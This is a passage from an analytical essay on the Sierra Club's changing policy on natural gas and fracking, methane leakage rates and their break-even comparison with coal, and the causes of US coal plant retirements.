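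The number of wells lends some support to the stronger claim. Even if good regulation limited water contamination to one well in a hundred, 80,000 wells would still produce 800 cases. Some harm might also take decades to appear. Scientific American's *If Natural Gas Is Less Noxious Than Coal* quoted Mario Salazar, an engineer who had advised the Environmental Protection Agency on underground waste wells for 25 years. He expected Americans to discover "in 10 to 100 years" that most of their groundwater was polluted. His prediction is very loose and also covers other industries' waste, but a regulator would struggle to rule it out.

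Still, rules can make drilling safer even if they can't make it safe, and the Club's own campaigners thought so. In her written statement to a Senate committee (Nardone 2013), Deborah Nardone, who directed the Club's gas campaign, said that no amount of regulation would make fracking safe or acceptable, but still asked for strong federal rules. Burger saw a danger in this. Two chapters had helped write state rules in the hope of stopping fracking, but the resulting rules appeared to have the Club's endorsement.

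### Climate and distraction

Burning gas emits carbon dioxide, however well the wells are regulated. On its campaign website, the Sierra Club cited the International Energy Agency's finding that a worldwide switch from coal to gas would lead to more than 3.5 degrees Celsius of warming, without counting leaks. This is a good argument against relying on gas permanently, but it doesn't show that gas is worse than coal, because a world that kept burning coal would warm even more.

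Opponents also pointed to methane leaks. McKibben (2016), in *Global Warming’s Terrifying New Chemistry*, relied heavily on a Harvard study of atmospheric methane to argue that the United States might have got the chemistry "really wrong" when it turned to gas. The source of atmospheric methane is harder to determine than the amount, and the Breakthrough Institute's *Bill McKibben’s Misleading New Chemistry* replied that the study did not show that gas production had caused the rise in emissions.

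McKibben made the distraction argument against gas in The New York Review of Books (2012). When fossil fuels were becoming scarce and expensive, he wrote in a passage that Resilience's *Shale gas* (2012) reprinted, people could have taken the rising price as a signal to convert to sun and wind, but they went looking for more hydrocarbons instead. On this view, cheap gas does harm even without leaks or water pollution, because every wind farm has to compete with it. In 2014 McKibben urged people to "stop searching for a bridge and simply take the leap."

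This was the most ambitious of the arguments. It depended on investors who lost the chance to build gas plants turning to renewables rather than keeping their coal plants, and on renewables being nearly ready. Both were hard to know in advance. McKibben, who had been less certain earlier, counted himself among the environmentalists who had changed their minds, and said he had joined the active opposition to fracking only in the previous year.

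### Why residents and strategists disagreed

Even if Pope was right that gas was much better than coal, the climate benefit of a new well would be spread over everyone on Earth, while most of the noise, truck traffic and risk to water would fall on people within a few miles. A strategist in San Francisco who added up gains and losses across the country could want the well, while a family next to it could accept all of Pope's figures and still be worse off.

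MIT Technology Review's *Why Environmentalists Oppose One of the Best Ways to Cut Carbon Emissions* (2013) suggested that people may be wired to react more strongly to immediate problems like fracking than to distant ones like global warming. That may be part of it, but rational people could disagree about this too. The strategist was also thinking of local people, including those living below mountains blown up for coal in Appalachia or downwind of coal plants. They would gain if gas replaced coal, but they had no vote in the Atlantic Chapter.

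People in drilling areas were divided too. IEEE Spectrum's *Natural Gas's Contested Potential* reported that most residents in the area it covered supported the industry because of the money it would bring. A landowner with a lease might profit from a well while the neighbours got only truck traffic. The article added that residents who did worry were thinking about toxins in their water, while methane vented into the air was "an issue for the rest of us". People with different concerns could therefore oppose the same well.

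The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), Brune's former group, gave climate and health as reasons for a ban, and also cited communities' right to refuse drilling. Someone who accepts that right can support a ban without showing that it produces the best overall outcome. But the same right lets a community welcome drilling, which is in tension with a national ban.

### How the national Club changed its policy

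The Club's written policy had never favored gas as strongly as Pope did. According to a chapter's summary on the Sierra Club website, the policy before 2011 classed existing gas fields as "transitional", meaning that the Club would tolerate them for now but sought to eliminate them in the long run. After Pope's 2008 interview, the Club's press secretary wrote a letter denying that its position had changed, and Darbonne, the executive editor of *Oil and Gas Investor*, published it.

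Brune met delegates from New York and Pennsylvania within two days of starting work in March 2010. Burger wrote that the Club soon stopped calling gas "clean" and removed all mention of a "bridge" fuel from its energy policy. That timing is doubtful, because the Club's *Energy Resources Policy* lists no amendments between May 2009 and July 2011, and Mann was still calling gas a necessary transition fuel in September 2010. The Club most likely began to drop the language from its public statements in 2010 and rewrote the policy in 2011.

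The Sierra Club's board hardened its gas policy before adopting it on 25 July 2011. In a draft, the Club had praised gas for producing no mercury or coal ash and using less water than coal. In the final version, it conceded only that gas "may burn cleaner" and called it "far from clean". The board also added a strong preference for replacing coal with renewables instead of gas. It set a goal of using "as little natural gas as possible" and ending nearly all use by 2050. Brune was stating a six-month-old policy when he took that line in February 2012.

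The Sierra Club's bigger change in 2012 was to oppose new gas power plants. Brune told a reporter in May that the Club would prevent them "wherever we can", according to National Journal's *War Over Natural Gas About to Escalate* (2012). He said gas now looked much worse for the climate than the Club had thought, and renewables much more available. The Club's Beyond Natural Gas campaign was more cautious about drilling. In the campaign's factsheet, the Club asked mainly for stronger rules and for protection of parks, though it also promised to block every terminal for exporting gas by ship.

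The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called this a "classic bait-and-switch" in *Sierra Club vs. Natural gas*. The complaint had some basis, since Pope had publicly welcomed more gas production only four years earlier. But he had made the Club's support sound firmer than it was in its written policy, and Brune gave reasons for the change that anyone could check.

The Club still wouldn't let chapters campaign for statewide bans. Chapter delegates had rejected a resolution against all fracking in September 2010. A year later, after the Club had encouraged members to host screenings of *Gasland*, they voted 34 to 20 to let chapters seek bans in their own states. The board refused on 21 June 2012, by eight votes to three. Chin and Scott (2012), in *Board decision on CCL resolution to allow chapters to support statewide bans*, explained the decision and gave the results of a survey of chapters in 33 states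 with actual or proposed fracking:

| Position on seeking a statewide ban | Chapters |
|---|---|
| Interested | 7 |
| Not now, perhaps later | 8 |
| Not interested | 12 |
| No reply | 6 |

The interested chapters included New York, New Jersey and Vermont, but not Texas, Oklahoma, Louisiana or Wyoming, which are all big producers. Living near wells evidently didn't make people favour a ban if they thought they couldn't win one. The survey supports EDF's view that bans were unrealistic where the industry was already large.

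The board finally adopted a policy against fracking itself after chapter leaders asked for a shorter, more emphatic one. The Sierra Club (2014) reported that the board had adopted the policy at its November meeting, along with a goal of carbon-free electricity by 2030. The current text, Sierra Club's *Fracking for Natural Gas and Oil* (2015), is dated 22 January 2015, perhaps because the board settled the final wording then. It lets each chapter choose between bans, moratoria and stronger regulation. It also says, without citing a source, that fracking has contaminated the drinking water of hundreds of thousands of Americans.

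By January 2016 the Club's board had also decided to oppose new gas-fired power plants, including "peaking" plants that run only when demand is high. The Sierra Club (2016) explained that such plants divert money from clean energy, which is the Atlantic Chapter's distraction argument. The leaders of Beyond Coal, the campaign Chesapeake had helped fund, supported the change.

The Club has kept to this position. It marked utilities down in its 2025 scorecard for planning new gas plants (pv magazine, *Utilities give more gas to fossil fuels*, 2025). In February 2026 it launched a public tracker of planned gas plants, and its Beyond Coal director called the planned construction "unacceptable" (Sierra Club, 2026).

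### What happens to coal if gas is blocked

The most serious objection is that a utility blocked from replacing a coal plant with a gas plant may keep running the coal plant, with its soot and carbon dioxide emissions, rather than build a wind farm.

The objection applies much more to power plants than to wells. If one state bans drilling, its utilities can buy gas from another state, so the ban probably does little to keep coal burning. It also does little to reduce the use of gas. The Club's staff saw this problem in 2012 and proposed a compromise. A chapter could seek a statewide ban if it had a credible plan for replacing coal, nuclear power and gas with clean energy, so that the state wouldn't need to import more gas. Chin and Scott report that the staff who wrote the proposal, Brune and the board all questioned whether it was practical.

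Their doubts give reason to question the usual reply to the objection, that efficiency and renewables could fill the gap. In 2010 wind and solar together supplied a little over 2 percent of American electricity. Solar power cost several times as much as power from gas, and wind could compete mainly in windy places with the help of tax credits. The Club's 2011 policy called for an end to coal, then almost 45 percent of the supply, by 2030. Without more gas, the country would have had to save or replace about 2.4 percentage points of its electricity every year, roughly as much as all its existing wind and solar produced. By comparison, the Nicholas Institute reported that coal's share fell from 49 percent in 2005 to about a third in 2015, about 1.6 points a year, while gas was growing fast.

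The Club also wanted to retire nuclear plants when their licences ran out, which would have widened the gap. Nuclear power supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity and emitted almost no carbon dioxide. Efficiency was cheap and could have covered part of the gap, but at 2010 costs the reply was weak as a plan for replacing coal quickly. It was a stronger argument against building a particular new gas plant, which might run for 40 years while its competitors got cheaper.

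The reply is much stronger today. The Club now calls wind and solar the cheapest forms of energy. The Club is not a neutral source, but EDF's Brownstein largely agrees. Gas turbines have become more expensive, and buyers wait years for them.

The case that new gas replaces coal has also become weaker. St. John's *Utilities are doing even worse on climate* reports that the 75 large utilities in the Club's 2025 scorecard planned to build 118 gigawatts of gas plants by 2035, up from 51 in 2021. They planned to close only 29 percent of their coal capacity by 2030, down from 35 percent two years earlier. Many utilities were keeping coal and adding gas, largely because they expected new data centres to need the power. If that demand is real, blocking the gas plants could still mean burning more coal, but otherwise customers will pay for plants that weren't needed.

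Low costs don't guarantee that anyone will build renewables in time, though. The same utilities planned only enough wind and solar to meet 32 percent of what they would need by 2035 to replace fossil fuels and supply new demand. Tax credits for wind and solar were also due to end in mid-2026. Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest utility, estimated that it would still need some fossil fuel plants in 2045 and so couldn't be carbon-free by then, according to the American Action Forum (2026). Dominion has an interest in that conclusion because it wants to build more gas plants. The Club could still oppose new gas plants while accepting that some old ones will run when wind and solar fall short, but this would conflict with its goal of carbon-free electricity by 2030, which the country has almost no chance of meeting.

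## Whether gas is better for the climate than coal once leaks are counted

Replacing a coal plant with a gas plant, as Pope hoped utilities would, helps the climate only if nearly all the methane reaches the plant. Burning a kilogram of methane produces 2.75 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A kilogram that escapes unburned causes as much warming over the next 20 years as 82.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which is 30 times as much as burning it would cause. If just over 3 percent of the gas leaks, the total warming from the gas over those 20 years therefore doubles.

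A gas's global warming potential (GWP) is the warming a kilogram of it causes over a set period, divided by the warming from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. Methane's GWP is 82.5 over 20 years but only 29.8 over 100 years, because methane breaks down in about a decade while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. Both numbers are for methane from fossil fuels and come from the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body.

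### The break-even leakage rate

The break-even leakage rate is the rate at which electricity from gas warms the climate as much as electricity from coal. Working it out for one kilowatt-hour takes four numbers:

- C, the kilograms of carbon dioxide from the coal plant
- G, the kilograms of carbon dioxide from the gas plant
- m, the kilograms of methane the gas plant burns
- the GWP of methane over the chosen period

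Let L be the share of produced gas that leaks. The plant burns the remaining share, 1 − L, so for every kilogram it burns, L/(1 − L) kilograms have leaked. Multiplying the leaked methane by its GWP converts it into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Gas and coal are equally bad when

C = G + GWP × m × L/(1 − L)

which rearranges to

L/(1 − L) = (C − G)/(GWP × m)

A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so a gas plant with an efficiency of 50 percent needs 7.2 megajoules of heat to generate one. Methane gives about 50 megajoules per kilogram, so the plant burns 0.144 kg of methane (m) and emits about 0.40 kg of carbon dioxide (G). A fairly typical coal plant emits about 0.95 kg for the same electricity. Over 20 years, the right-hand side is 0.55/(82.5 × 0.144), or about 0.047, which makes the break-even leak rate L roughly 4.5 percent. Over 100 years, L is about 11 percent.

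An older gas plant that is 40 percent efficient burns more gas for the same electricity. Its break-even leak rate is about 3 percent over 20 years and 8 percent over 100 years.

The inputs agree with published figures. *Methane and the greenhouse-gas footprint of natural gas from shale formations* (Howarth, Santoro and Ingraffea, 2011) gives the carbon in gas as 15 grams per megajoule, which also works out to 0.40 kg of carbon dioxide for 7.2 megajoules. For coal, *Evaluating net life-cycle greenhouse gas emissions intensities from gas and coal* (Gordon, Reuland and colleagues, 2023) reports a median of 0.98 kg per kilowatt-hour across earlier studies, which included emissions from mining and transport.

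The formula omits two effects of using coal. Coal mines leak methane too, which makes coal worse and raises the break-even rate. Burning coal also releases sulfur, which briefly cools the climate and lowers the break-even rate.

### Why published thresholds differ so much

Most thresholds for power plants are close to these results. Resources for the Future's *Understanding a new study on oil and gas methane emissions* gives about 4 percent over 20 years and 8 percent over 100. *On the climate benefit of a coal-to-gas shift* (Ladage, Blumenberg and colleagues, 2021) gives 4.9 and 9.8 percent for German power plants over the same periods. The choice of period makes the biggest difference. In the tests reported in *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026), the GWP, which depends on the period chosen, had the largest effect on estimates of total American emissions,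 followed by the leakage rates.

The best-known threshold, 3.2 percent, comes from a 2012 paper by Ramón Alvarez, EDF's Steven Hamburg and others. They asked when switching a continuously emitting plant from coal to gas would start to help the climate. At first none of the leaked methane has broken down, so gas is better from the start only if less than 3.2 percent leaks. Over time the older methane breaks down while carbon dioxide builds up. According to The Breakthrough Institute, the threshold rises to nearly 4 percent after 20 years and 6 percent after 60, but people often quote 3.2 percent as if it applied to every period.

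EDF later lowered its near-term threshold to 2.7 percent. Scientific American's *Methane Leaks Erase Some of the Climate Benefits of Natural Gas* reports that Energy In Depth, a project of an oil and gas trade association, called EDF's method an outlier and cited thresholds of 5 to 9 percent. Hamburg replied that real-world emissions are continuous. He was right about that, since a power plant keeps emitting for as long as it runs. But EDF's low threshold shows only whether gas helps immediately, and a utility could reasonably accept more warming than coal would cause for a few years in exchange for less over the century.

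Counting methane from coal mines raises the 20-year break-even rate in the worked example from 4.5 percent to about 4.8 percent for surface coal and 6 percent for deep coal. These figures use the assumption in *A commentary on "The greenhouse-gas footprint of natural gas in shale formations"* (Cathles, Brown and colleagues, 2011) that surface mines release 2.3 cubic metres of methane per ton of coal and deep mines release 8.4.

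Gordon and colleagues used an IPCC figure of 18 cubic metres and found break-even rates of 4.7 percent over 20 years and 7.6 percent over 100. Their 20-year result is close to the 4.5 percent in the example above, but partly by coincidence, because they compared the fuels by heat content, which ignores the higher efficiency of gas plants. Without mine methane, that comparison would give a 20-year rate of only about 2.4 percent. They chose it because most gas goes to homes, businesses and factories, not power plants. That makes sense for judging gas in general, but Pope and EDF were defending gas as a replacement for coal in power plants.

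The 0.2 percent threshold also comes from Gordon and colleagues, and it depends on sulfur. Sulfur dioxide from a coal plant forms tiny particles that reflect sunlight. They fall out of the air within days, but a running plant keeps replacing them. In one scenario, the coal was 1.5 percent sulfur, scrubbers removed 90 percent of the sulfur dioxide, and the mines leaked no methane. Gas that leaked just 0.2 percent was then as bad for the climate as coal over 20 years. With mine methane at the IPCC rate, the threshold was 1 percent over 20 years and 3.3 percent over 100.

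The American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, objected to the 0.2 percent figure in a commentary. It argued that mines with almost no methane are unusual, that the comparison ignored efficiency, and that the brief cooling from sulfur pollution can't offset long-lasting warming. The association has an obvious interest in the answer, but it was right about the mines. According to the IEA's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*, coal operations worldwide emit about 43 million tonnes of methane a year, more than the 36 million tonnes from natural gas. The association's argument about cooling goes too far, because sulfur does cool the climate while the coal plant runs. Gordon and colleagues acknowledged large uncertainties in the effect of sulfur. The 0.2 percent threshold is best treated as an extreme case. Even if it were accurate, it would be a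 poor reason to keep burning coal, because the same sulfur pollution makes people ill.

### Howarth against Cathles

Robert Howarth, an ecologist at Cornell University, brought the leaks to wide attention in April 2011. He and his co-authors estimated that 3.6 to 7.9 percent of the methane from a shale gas well escapes over its lifetime, compared with 1.7 to 6 percent for a conventional well. They calculated that shale gas was at least 20 percent worse for the climate than coal over 20 years, and perhaps more than twice as bad, but that the two were comparable over 100 years.

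Howarth and colleagues combined government reports and industry documents rather than taking their own measurements. Their sources included data from two shale formations and three similar formations in sandstone. Most of the difference between shale and conventional wells came from the days after fracking, when water flows back up the well and brings gas with it. They warned that many of these numbers came from PowerPoint slides and were poorly documented. For their highest estimate of pipeline losses, they used gas that Texas companies couldn't account for, which includes theft and faulty meters as well as leaks.

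Lawrence Cathles, a geologist at the same university, replied with three co-authors later that year. They wrote that several of the documents described gas that companies had captured rather than released. For the Haynesville Shale in Louisiana, Howarth's team had used a rate close to the wells' peak production, although a well still full of water can't produce gas that fast. Cathles and his co-authors also argued that existing equipment could cut these losses by about 90 percent, and that the two fuels should be compared over 100 years rather than 20 and per unit of electricity. Assuming a leakage rate of 2.2 percent, they concluded that gas did a third to a half as much harm as coal.

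Cathles and colleagues were right to compare the fuels as sources of electricity, because power plants burn nearly all American coal. But they paired gas plants of 60 percent efficiency with old coal plants of 30 percent, which is close to the best case for gas. Their preference for a 100-year time horizon was also less clearly right than they suggested. They quoted a climate scientist's argument that carbon dioxide alone determines the long-run climate, but people alive today could reasonably care about the next 20 years too.

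Howarth's team stood by its estimates, and *Response to Howarth's Reply* (2012) shows the two sides still disagreed on the same main points. Neither side had new measurements, so more argument was unlikely to settle how much gas was escaping.

### Measuring the leaks

EDF's methane project produced many of the missing measurements. In *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (2018), Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues combined these with other measurements and estimated that the industry had leaked 2.3 percent of American gas production in 2015. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated about 1.4 percent.

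The researchers relied mainly on measurements taken downwind of whole sites, with little or no warning to the operators. This partly answered Greenpeace's complaint about industry influence on EDF's first study. They checked the results against aircraft measurements in nine areas that produce about 30 percent of the country's gas, and the two methods agreed. Foundations paid for EDF's authors and some related studies, and three federal agencies supported others. The main paper's funding statement lists no gas companies, though companies had paid for part of the wider project.

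The EPA had estimated leaks by multiplying the amount of each type of equipment by a standard leak rate. Alvarez and colleagues thought this missed leaks from malfunctioning equipment. Researchers had earlier surveyed about 8,000 sites with infrared cameras and seen large plumes at only about 4 percent of them, and 90 percent of those plumes came from storage tanks.

The national figure of 2.3 percent was almost the same as Cathles's assumption and below Howarth's range for shale gas, but Howarth was right that the official figures were too low. The measurements can't show whether he was also right about new shale wells in 2010, because by 2015 federal rules had started to limit releases of gas after fracking.

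Later researchers found much higher rates in some places. EDF used a European satellite to study the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico, and found that 3.7 percent of the gas escaped between May 2018 and March 2019. In 2024, Evan Sherwin and colleagues published results from about a million aircraft measurements. They found that about 3 percent of the gas leaked overall, roughly three times the government's estimate for the same activities. Regional rates ranged from 0.75 percent in Pennsylvania to 9.63 percent in the Permian.

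The 3 percent figure is probably too high for American gas as a whole. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Fact-Free U.S. Energy Policy Metastasizes* says the aerial survey covered regions with 52 percent of onshore oil production but only 29 percent of gas production, and oil regions tend to leak more. It also describes a February 2025 study in which 70 percent of leaked methane came from smaller, scattered sources. By contrast, Sherwin's team found that fewer than 1 percent of measurements accounted for more than half of emissions. If small leaks matter as much as the later study suggests, repairing the largest ones won't be enough.

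Researchers can get the leakage rate wrong even if they measure the escaping methane perfectly, because the rate also depends on how much methane was in the gas that companies produced, which varies from place to place. *High resolution national mapping natural gas* (Burdeau, Sherwin and colleagues, 2025) mapped methane content more accurately and found that earlier estimates of the loss rate were more than 50 percent too low in some regions.

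Appalachia has leaked much less. A survey there from March to October 2025 found that 0.52 percent of the gas escaped across the full supply chain, according to the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* article "Methane Intensity Study Finds Lowest Levels in Appalachian Basin". The survey covered about 31,800 square miles and nearly 6,600 oil and gas sites. A coalition of gas companies, including EQT, ran it with the University of Texas and Colorado State University. EQT had also helped found the Center for Sustainable Shale Development.

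An industry survey with such a favourable result needs outside confirmation. Sherwin's aircraft measurements provide some, since their figure of 0.75 percent is also low. The Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that data from EDF's MethaneSAT agreed with the survey, although EDF lost contact with the satellite partway through. The survey also found that older, conventional wells caused nearly two-thirds of the region's oil and gas methane emissions while producing less than 2 percent of its gas.

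### What the measurements mean for coal and gas

At these leakage rates, the formula gives the following results for a 50 percent efficient gas plant. The comparison uses the coal plant from the earlier example and again excludes mine methane and sulfur.

| Leakage rate | Where | Warming compared with coal, 20 years | Warming compared with coal, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No leaks | 58% less | 58% less |
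| 0.52% | Appalachia, 2025 | 52% less | 56% less |
| 2.3% | United States, 2015 | 29% less | 48% less |
| 3% | Sherwin's regions together | 20% less | 44% less |
| 9.63% | Permian, highest rate | 75% more | 10% less |

Measured over 20 years, leaks at the 2015 national rate eliminated about half of gas's climate advantage over coal. A gas plant with an efficiency of 40 percent would have been only 11 percent better than coal over that period. At the highest Permian leak rate, such a plant would be worse than coal even over 100 years.

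The Permian figure, however, probably exaggerates the harm from burning Permian gas, because it counts all the escaped methane against the electricity. Companies drill there mainly for oil, and the gas comes up with it. Many lack the pipelines to collect it all, so they burn some off or release it. If a utility stopped buying Permian gas, most of the drilling would continue, and companies might waste more gas. In Pennsylvania, where companies drill for the gas itself, leaks depend much more directly on demand for gas.

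Hamburg emphasised in 2020 that leaks are not an inherent part of using gas, and that companies could cut them by more than a factor of ten. Appalachia's low leak rate supports his claim, as does MethaneSAT's comparison of New Mexico with West Texas. But low leak rates elsewhere don't reduce the emissions from the gas a utility buys if its own supplier leaks.

Exporting gas makes the comparison less favourable to gas, because companies use energy to liquefy and ship it and lose more methane on the way. Howarth estimated in 2024 that exported American gas was 33 percent worse than coal, assuming that 2.8 percent of production leaked, according to Gas Outlook's *LNG is worse for the climate than coal*. The Center for LNG, an industry trade association, called his study flawed. His estimate doesn't apply to gas piped to a plant from a nearby field, which was the kind Pope preferred.

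### Whether methane cancelled two-thirds of American emission cuts

Opponents of gas have also claimed that methane cancelled about two-thirds of US emission cuts since 2005. The claim comes from an *Energy Policy* study by Kevin Kircher, an engineer at Purdue University. He found that the official cut of 17 percent might be about 5 percent once methane from the gas industry was properly counted, according to Gas Outlook's *Two-thirds of U.S. GHG cuts since 2005 wiped out by higher methane*.

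The Breakthrough Institute's *Methane matters, but doesn't eliminate gains from emissions reductions* reached a very different result. It estimated that carbon dioxide emissions from energy fell 13 percent, or 10 to 11 percent after counting leaks.

The period over which warming is measured could explain most of this gap. American gas production roughly doubled between 2005 and 2023. If 3 percent of the additional gas escaped, it would release about 11 million tonnes of methane a year. Over 20 years, each year's leaks would warm the climate as much as 0.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about three-quarters of a 17 percent cut in American emissions. Over 100 years, they would be equivalent to about a third of a billion tonnes, or roughly a quarter of the cut. The two-thirds claim therefore seems plausible over 20 years and much too high over 100, though these are rough sums.

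Even the 20-year version doesn't show that replacing coal with gas was useless, because it counts leaks from all the additional gas, including gas for heating, factories and export. About two-thirds of American gas use is outside the power sector. Switching from coal to gas can therefore reduce a power plant's harm to the climate even if the gas industry's total harm increases.

### What the Club could have known

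When the Club took its first gift from Chesapeake in 2007, scientists already knew that leaks could undermine the case for gas. In 2002, Katharine Hayhoe and colleagues had modelled the replacement of coal with gas, including the loss of the cooling effect of coal's sulfur emissions, and found that the switch reduced warming over a century but not over the first 20 years or so. According to Howarth's paper, they used 2.5 percent as their best estimate of losses and considered anything from 0.2 to 10 percent possible. With the IPCC's 2007 GWP, the formula gives a 20-year break-even rate of about 5 percent, well inside that range.

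Good measurements of gas leaks were hard to find. The EPA was still using leakage rates from a 1996 study of companies that had volunteered to take part. In 2009 the National Research Council noted that shale gas might have higher emissions than conventional gas. By late 2010 the EPA was calling some of its own rates outdated and possibly too low.

The Atlantic Chapter was therefore right in 2009 that nobody had proved shale gas better for the climate than coal. Pope's ranking of the fuels has held up fairly well for power plants, especially when warming is measured over a century. But the evidence he had in 2008 was only enough to say that gas would probably do less harm than coal in the long run and that the next 20 years were uncertain. He could also have said that companies should let independent researchers measure leaks at their wells, since EDF's whole methane project later cost less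 than Chesapeake gave the Club.

Some of the chapter's members lived above the Marcellus Shale, which turned out to be in the least leaky major gas basin in the country. Neither they nor Pope could have known this in 2009. The low leak rate weakens their climate argument against replacing coal with local gas, but not their concerns about water, trucks and noise.

Leakage rates could rise again if companies neglect their equipment, and any increase may become harder to notice. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program says the Trump administration is cutting funds for reducing emissions and eliminating important sources of data.

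## What replaced coal, and whether gas delayed renewables

Even without leaks, gas helps the climate only if it replaces coal. Pope expected that, while McKibben and the Atlantic Chapter expected cheap gas to crowd out wind and solar too. There is now good evidence that gas mostly replaced coal, at least until about 2019. It is much harder to tell how much wind and solar would have grown without gas.

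### How the electricity supply changed

Coal produced 48 percent of American electricity in 2007, the year of Chesapeake's first gift, according to Trachtman and Alder's *The Effects of Ownership Structure on Coal Plant Retirements in the U.S.* (2024). The table gives approximate shares for that year and two later ones. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants produced most of the electricity not shown in the table.

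| Source | 2007 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 48% | 33% | 17% |
| Natural gas | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Wind | 1% | 5% | 10–11% |
| Solar (without rooftop panels) | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 7% |

Between 2007 and 2015, coal lost 15 percentage points, while gas gained 11 and wind and solar together gained fewer than five. Over the next ten years, coal lost another 16 points, while wind and solar gained about 12 and gas only seven. Supporters of gas as a bridge could fairly claim that they predicted this order, but they had also called the bridge temporary, and gas had a larger share in 2025 than in 2015.

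Carbon dioxide from power plants fell by 32 percent between 2005 and 2019, from 2,544 to 1,724 million metric tons, according to *Electric power sector CO2 emissions drop as generation mix shifts* (2021) by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics agency. The EIA estimates that the switch from coal to gas accounted for 65 percent of the fall, and the growth of renewables for 30 percent.

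These percentages cover only carbon dioxide, so leaked methane would reduce the credit due to gas. They also leave out emissions that never happened because people used less electricity than expected. In an analysis of the years 2005 to 2017, EIA estimated that slower growth in demand had kept 654 million tons out of the air in 2017, slightly more than the 645 million tons from the cleaner mix of fuels. Pope and his critics both wanted the country to save energy first, and it seems to have mattered about as much as everything that happened to the fuels. (Some of the slower growth came from the recession.)

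EIA's figures also can't show what utilities would have done if gas had stayed expensive. They might have kept burning coal or bought more wind power.

### What closed the coal plants

Cheap gas was probably the main reason that Americans burned less coal. *The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors* (Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock, 2018) estimates how much different causes contributed to the 37 percent fall in coal production between 2008 and 2016. It uses monthly data for each state to estimate how coal's share of electricity responded to the price of coal relative to gas, allowing for the seasons, several air pollution rules and state laws that required renewable energy.

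One federal rule, on mercury and other toxic pollutants, took effect in every state at once, so Coglianese and colleagues couldn't measure its impact by comparing states. Instead they looked at which plants the owners planned to close. Between February 2011, before the government proposed the rule, and February 2012, when it was final, owners added 7.2 gigawatts of coal plants to the closures planned for 2015. The researchers estimated that falling forecasts of gas prices explained 2.0 gigawatts of this and the mercury rule the other 5.2, with a wide margin of error.

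Overall, they attributed 92 percent of the fall in coal production to cheaper gas, 6 percent to environmental regulation and 2 percent to the renewable energy laws. The 92 percent figure is less exact than it sounds. Together, the causes they measured should have cut the coal burned for electricity by 452 million short tons, but it fell by only 367 million. They put the other 85 million tons in a category for unexplained changes. Their model therefore overpredicts the decline and may overstate the effect of gas.

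Other economists attributed less of the decline to gas. As Coglianese and colleagues report, Houser, Bordoff and Marsters attributed 49 percent to cheap gas, 26 percent to weak demand and 18 percent to renewables. Houser and colleagues compared coal use with the government's 2006 forecast, which assumed demand would keep growing, whereas Coglianese and colleagues compared it with actual use in 2008. Either comparison is reasonable, but only the comparison with the forecast can attribute much of the decline to weak demand.

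Drake and York (2021), in *Kicking Ash*, tried to measure the effect of campaigning, which none of these economists did. They studied when coal units closed between 2008 and 2016. (A unit is a single boiler and generator, and many plants have several.) They used an accelerated failure time model, which estimates how much each influence shortens or lengthens the time until a unit closes. During that period, 348 units closed or switched to gas.

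Drake and York found that Beyond Coal shortened the expected life of a unit it targeted by an average of 24.4 months, more than any other influence they tested. As they wrote in The Conversation, a federal rule on pollution that drifts across state lines took about 21 months off each unit it affected. That rule applied to many more units, so its total effect was larger. They found no sign that the level of gas prices brought closures forward.

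This is consistent with the 92 percent, because a plant can burn less coal without closing. When gas is cheap for a few months, a utility runs its coal plants for fewer hours. Closing a plant permanently is a separate decision, and the owner may have strong reasons to keep it open. Trachtman and Alder explain that many utilities earn a return set by regulators on the plants they own, even if the plants can no longer compete. For these utilities, doing nothing is often the safest way to recover their money, though new rules and lawsuits make that harder.

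Still, gas prices probably had some effect on closures. Drake and York did find that steadier gas prices brought closures forward, and the fracking boom probably helped make prices steadier as well as lower. Some of the effect they found for steadier prices may therefore be due to fracking.

The estimate for Beyond Coal may be too high, because campaigners had every reason to choose units that already looked vulnerable, and a statistical model can correct only for weaknesses that someone has measured. If the estimate is right, the effect is large. Davis, Holladay and Sims (2021), in *Coal-Fired Power Plant Retirements in the U.S.*, estimated that a carbon tax of $51 a ton would bring retirements forward by about two years, roughly what the campaign seems to have achieved at the units it targeted.

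When a coal unit closes, other plants have to replace its electricity, and their emissions can offset part of the reduction. Drake and York estimated that other coal units supplied 40 percent of the replacement electricity. They still estimated that the retirements cut carbon dioxide emissions by a net 104 to 178 million tons a year.

People in the business tended to side with the economists. Hans Daniels, who ran a coal consultancy, said in *How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?* (Storrow, 2019) that the campaign's impact had "paled compared to cold, hard economics". Leah Stokes, who studies climate policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, replied that economics alone couldn't change the supply in every state. In Ohio, for example, regulators had agreed in 2015 to let a utility buy power from an affiliate's struggling coal and nuclear plants, but a federal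 agency blocked the plan.

Daniels and Stokes could both be right. The campaign sent lawyers to state hearings where environmental groups had seldom appeared before. One of their best arguments, that the coal plant cost more than the alternatives, depended on cheap gas or wind. In states like Ohio, somebody also had to point out the low prices. It may therefore be impossible to divide the credit between the campaign and low prices into percentages that add up to a hundred.

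### What the Chesapeake money bought

Very little of this credit belongs to Chesapeake's gifts, because they came too early. Drake and York measured a campaign that they date from 2011, after the Club had stopped taking its money. By 2021 that campaign had received more than $174 million from Bloomberg's foundation. At most, Chesapeake helped build the organisation that Bloomberg later expanded.

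The Club's own count of closures also starts too late. A Sierra Club (2020) press release announced the 300th coal plant to retire or promise to retire since 2010, when 530 were running. Sierra Club's *Beyond Coal* web page now lists 390 such plants and 140 still active. Both totals include plants that have only a planned closing date, and some owners have since changed their plans.

The gifts could have paid for stopping proposed coal plants. McClendon claimed the campaign had stopped 150 of them, and Brune said more than 160. Both figures are close to the total number of plants that developers had proposed in 2007. Some of those plants opened, including the large Prairie State plant in Illinois in 2012, so Brune must have been using a longer list.

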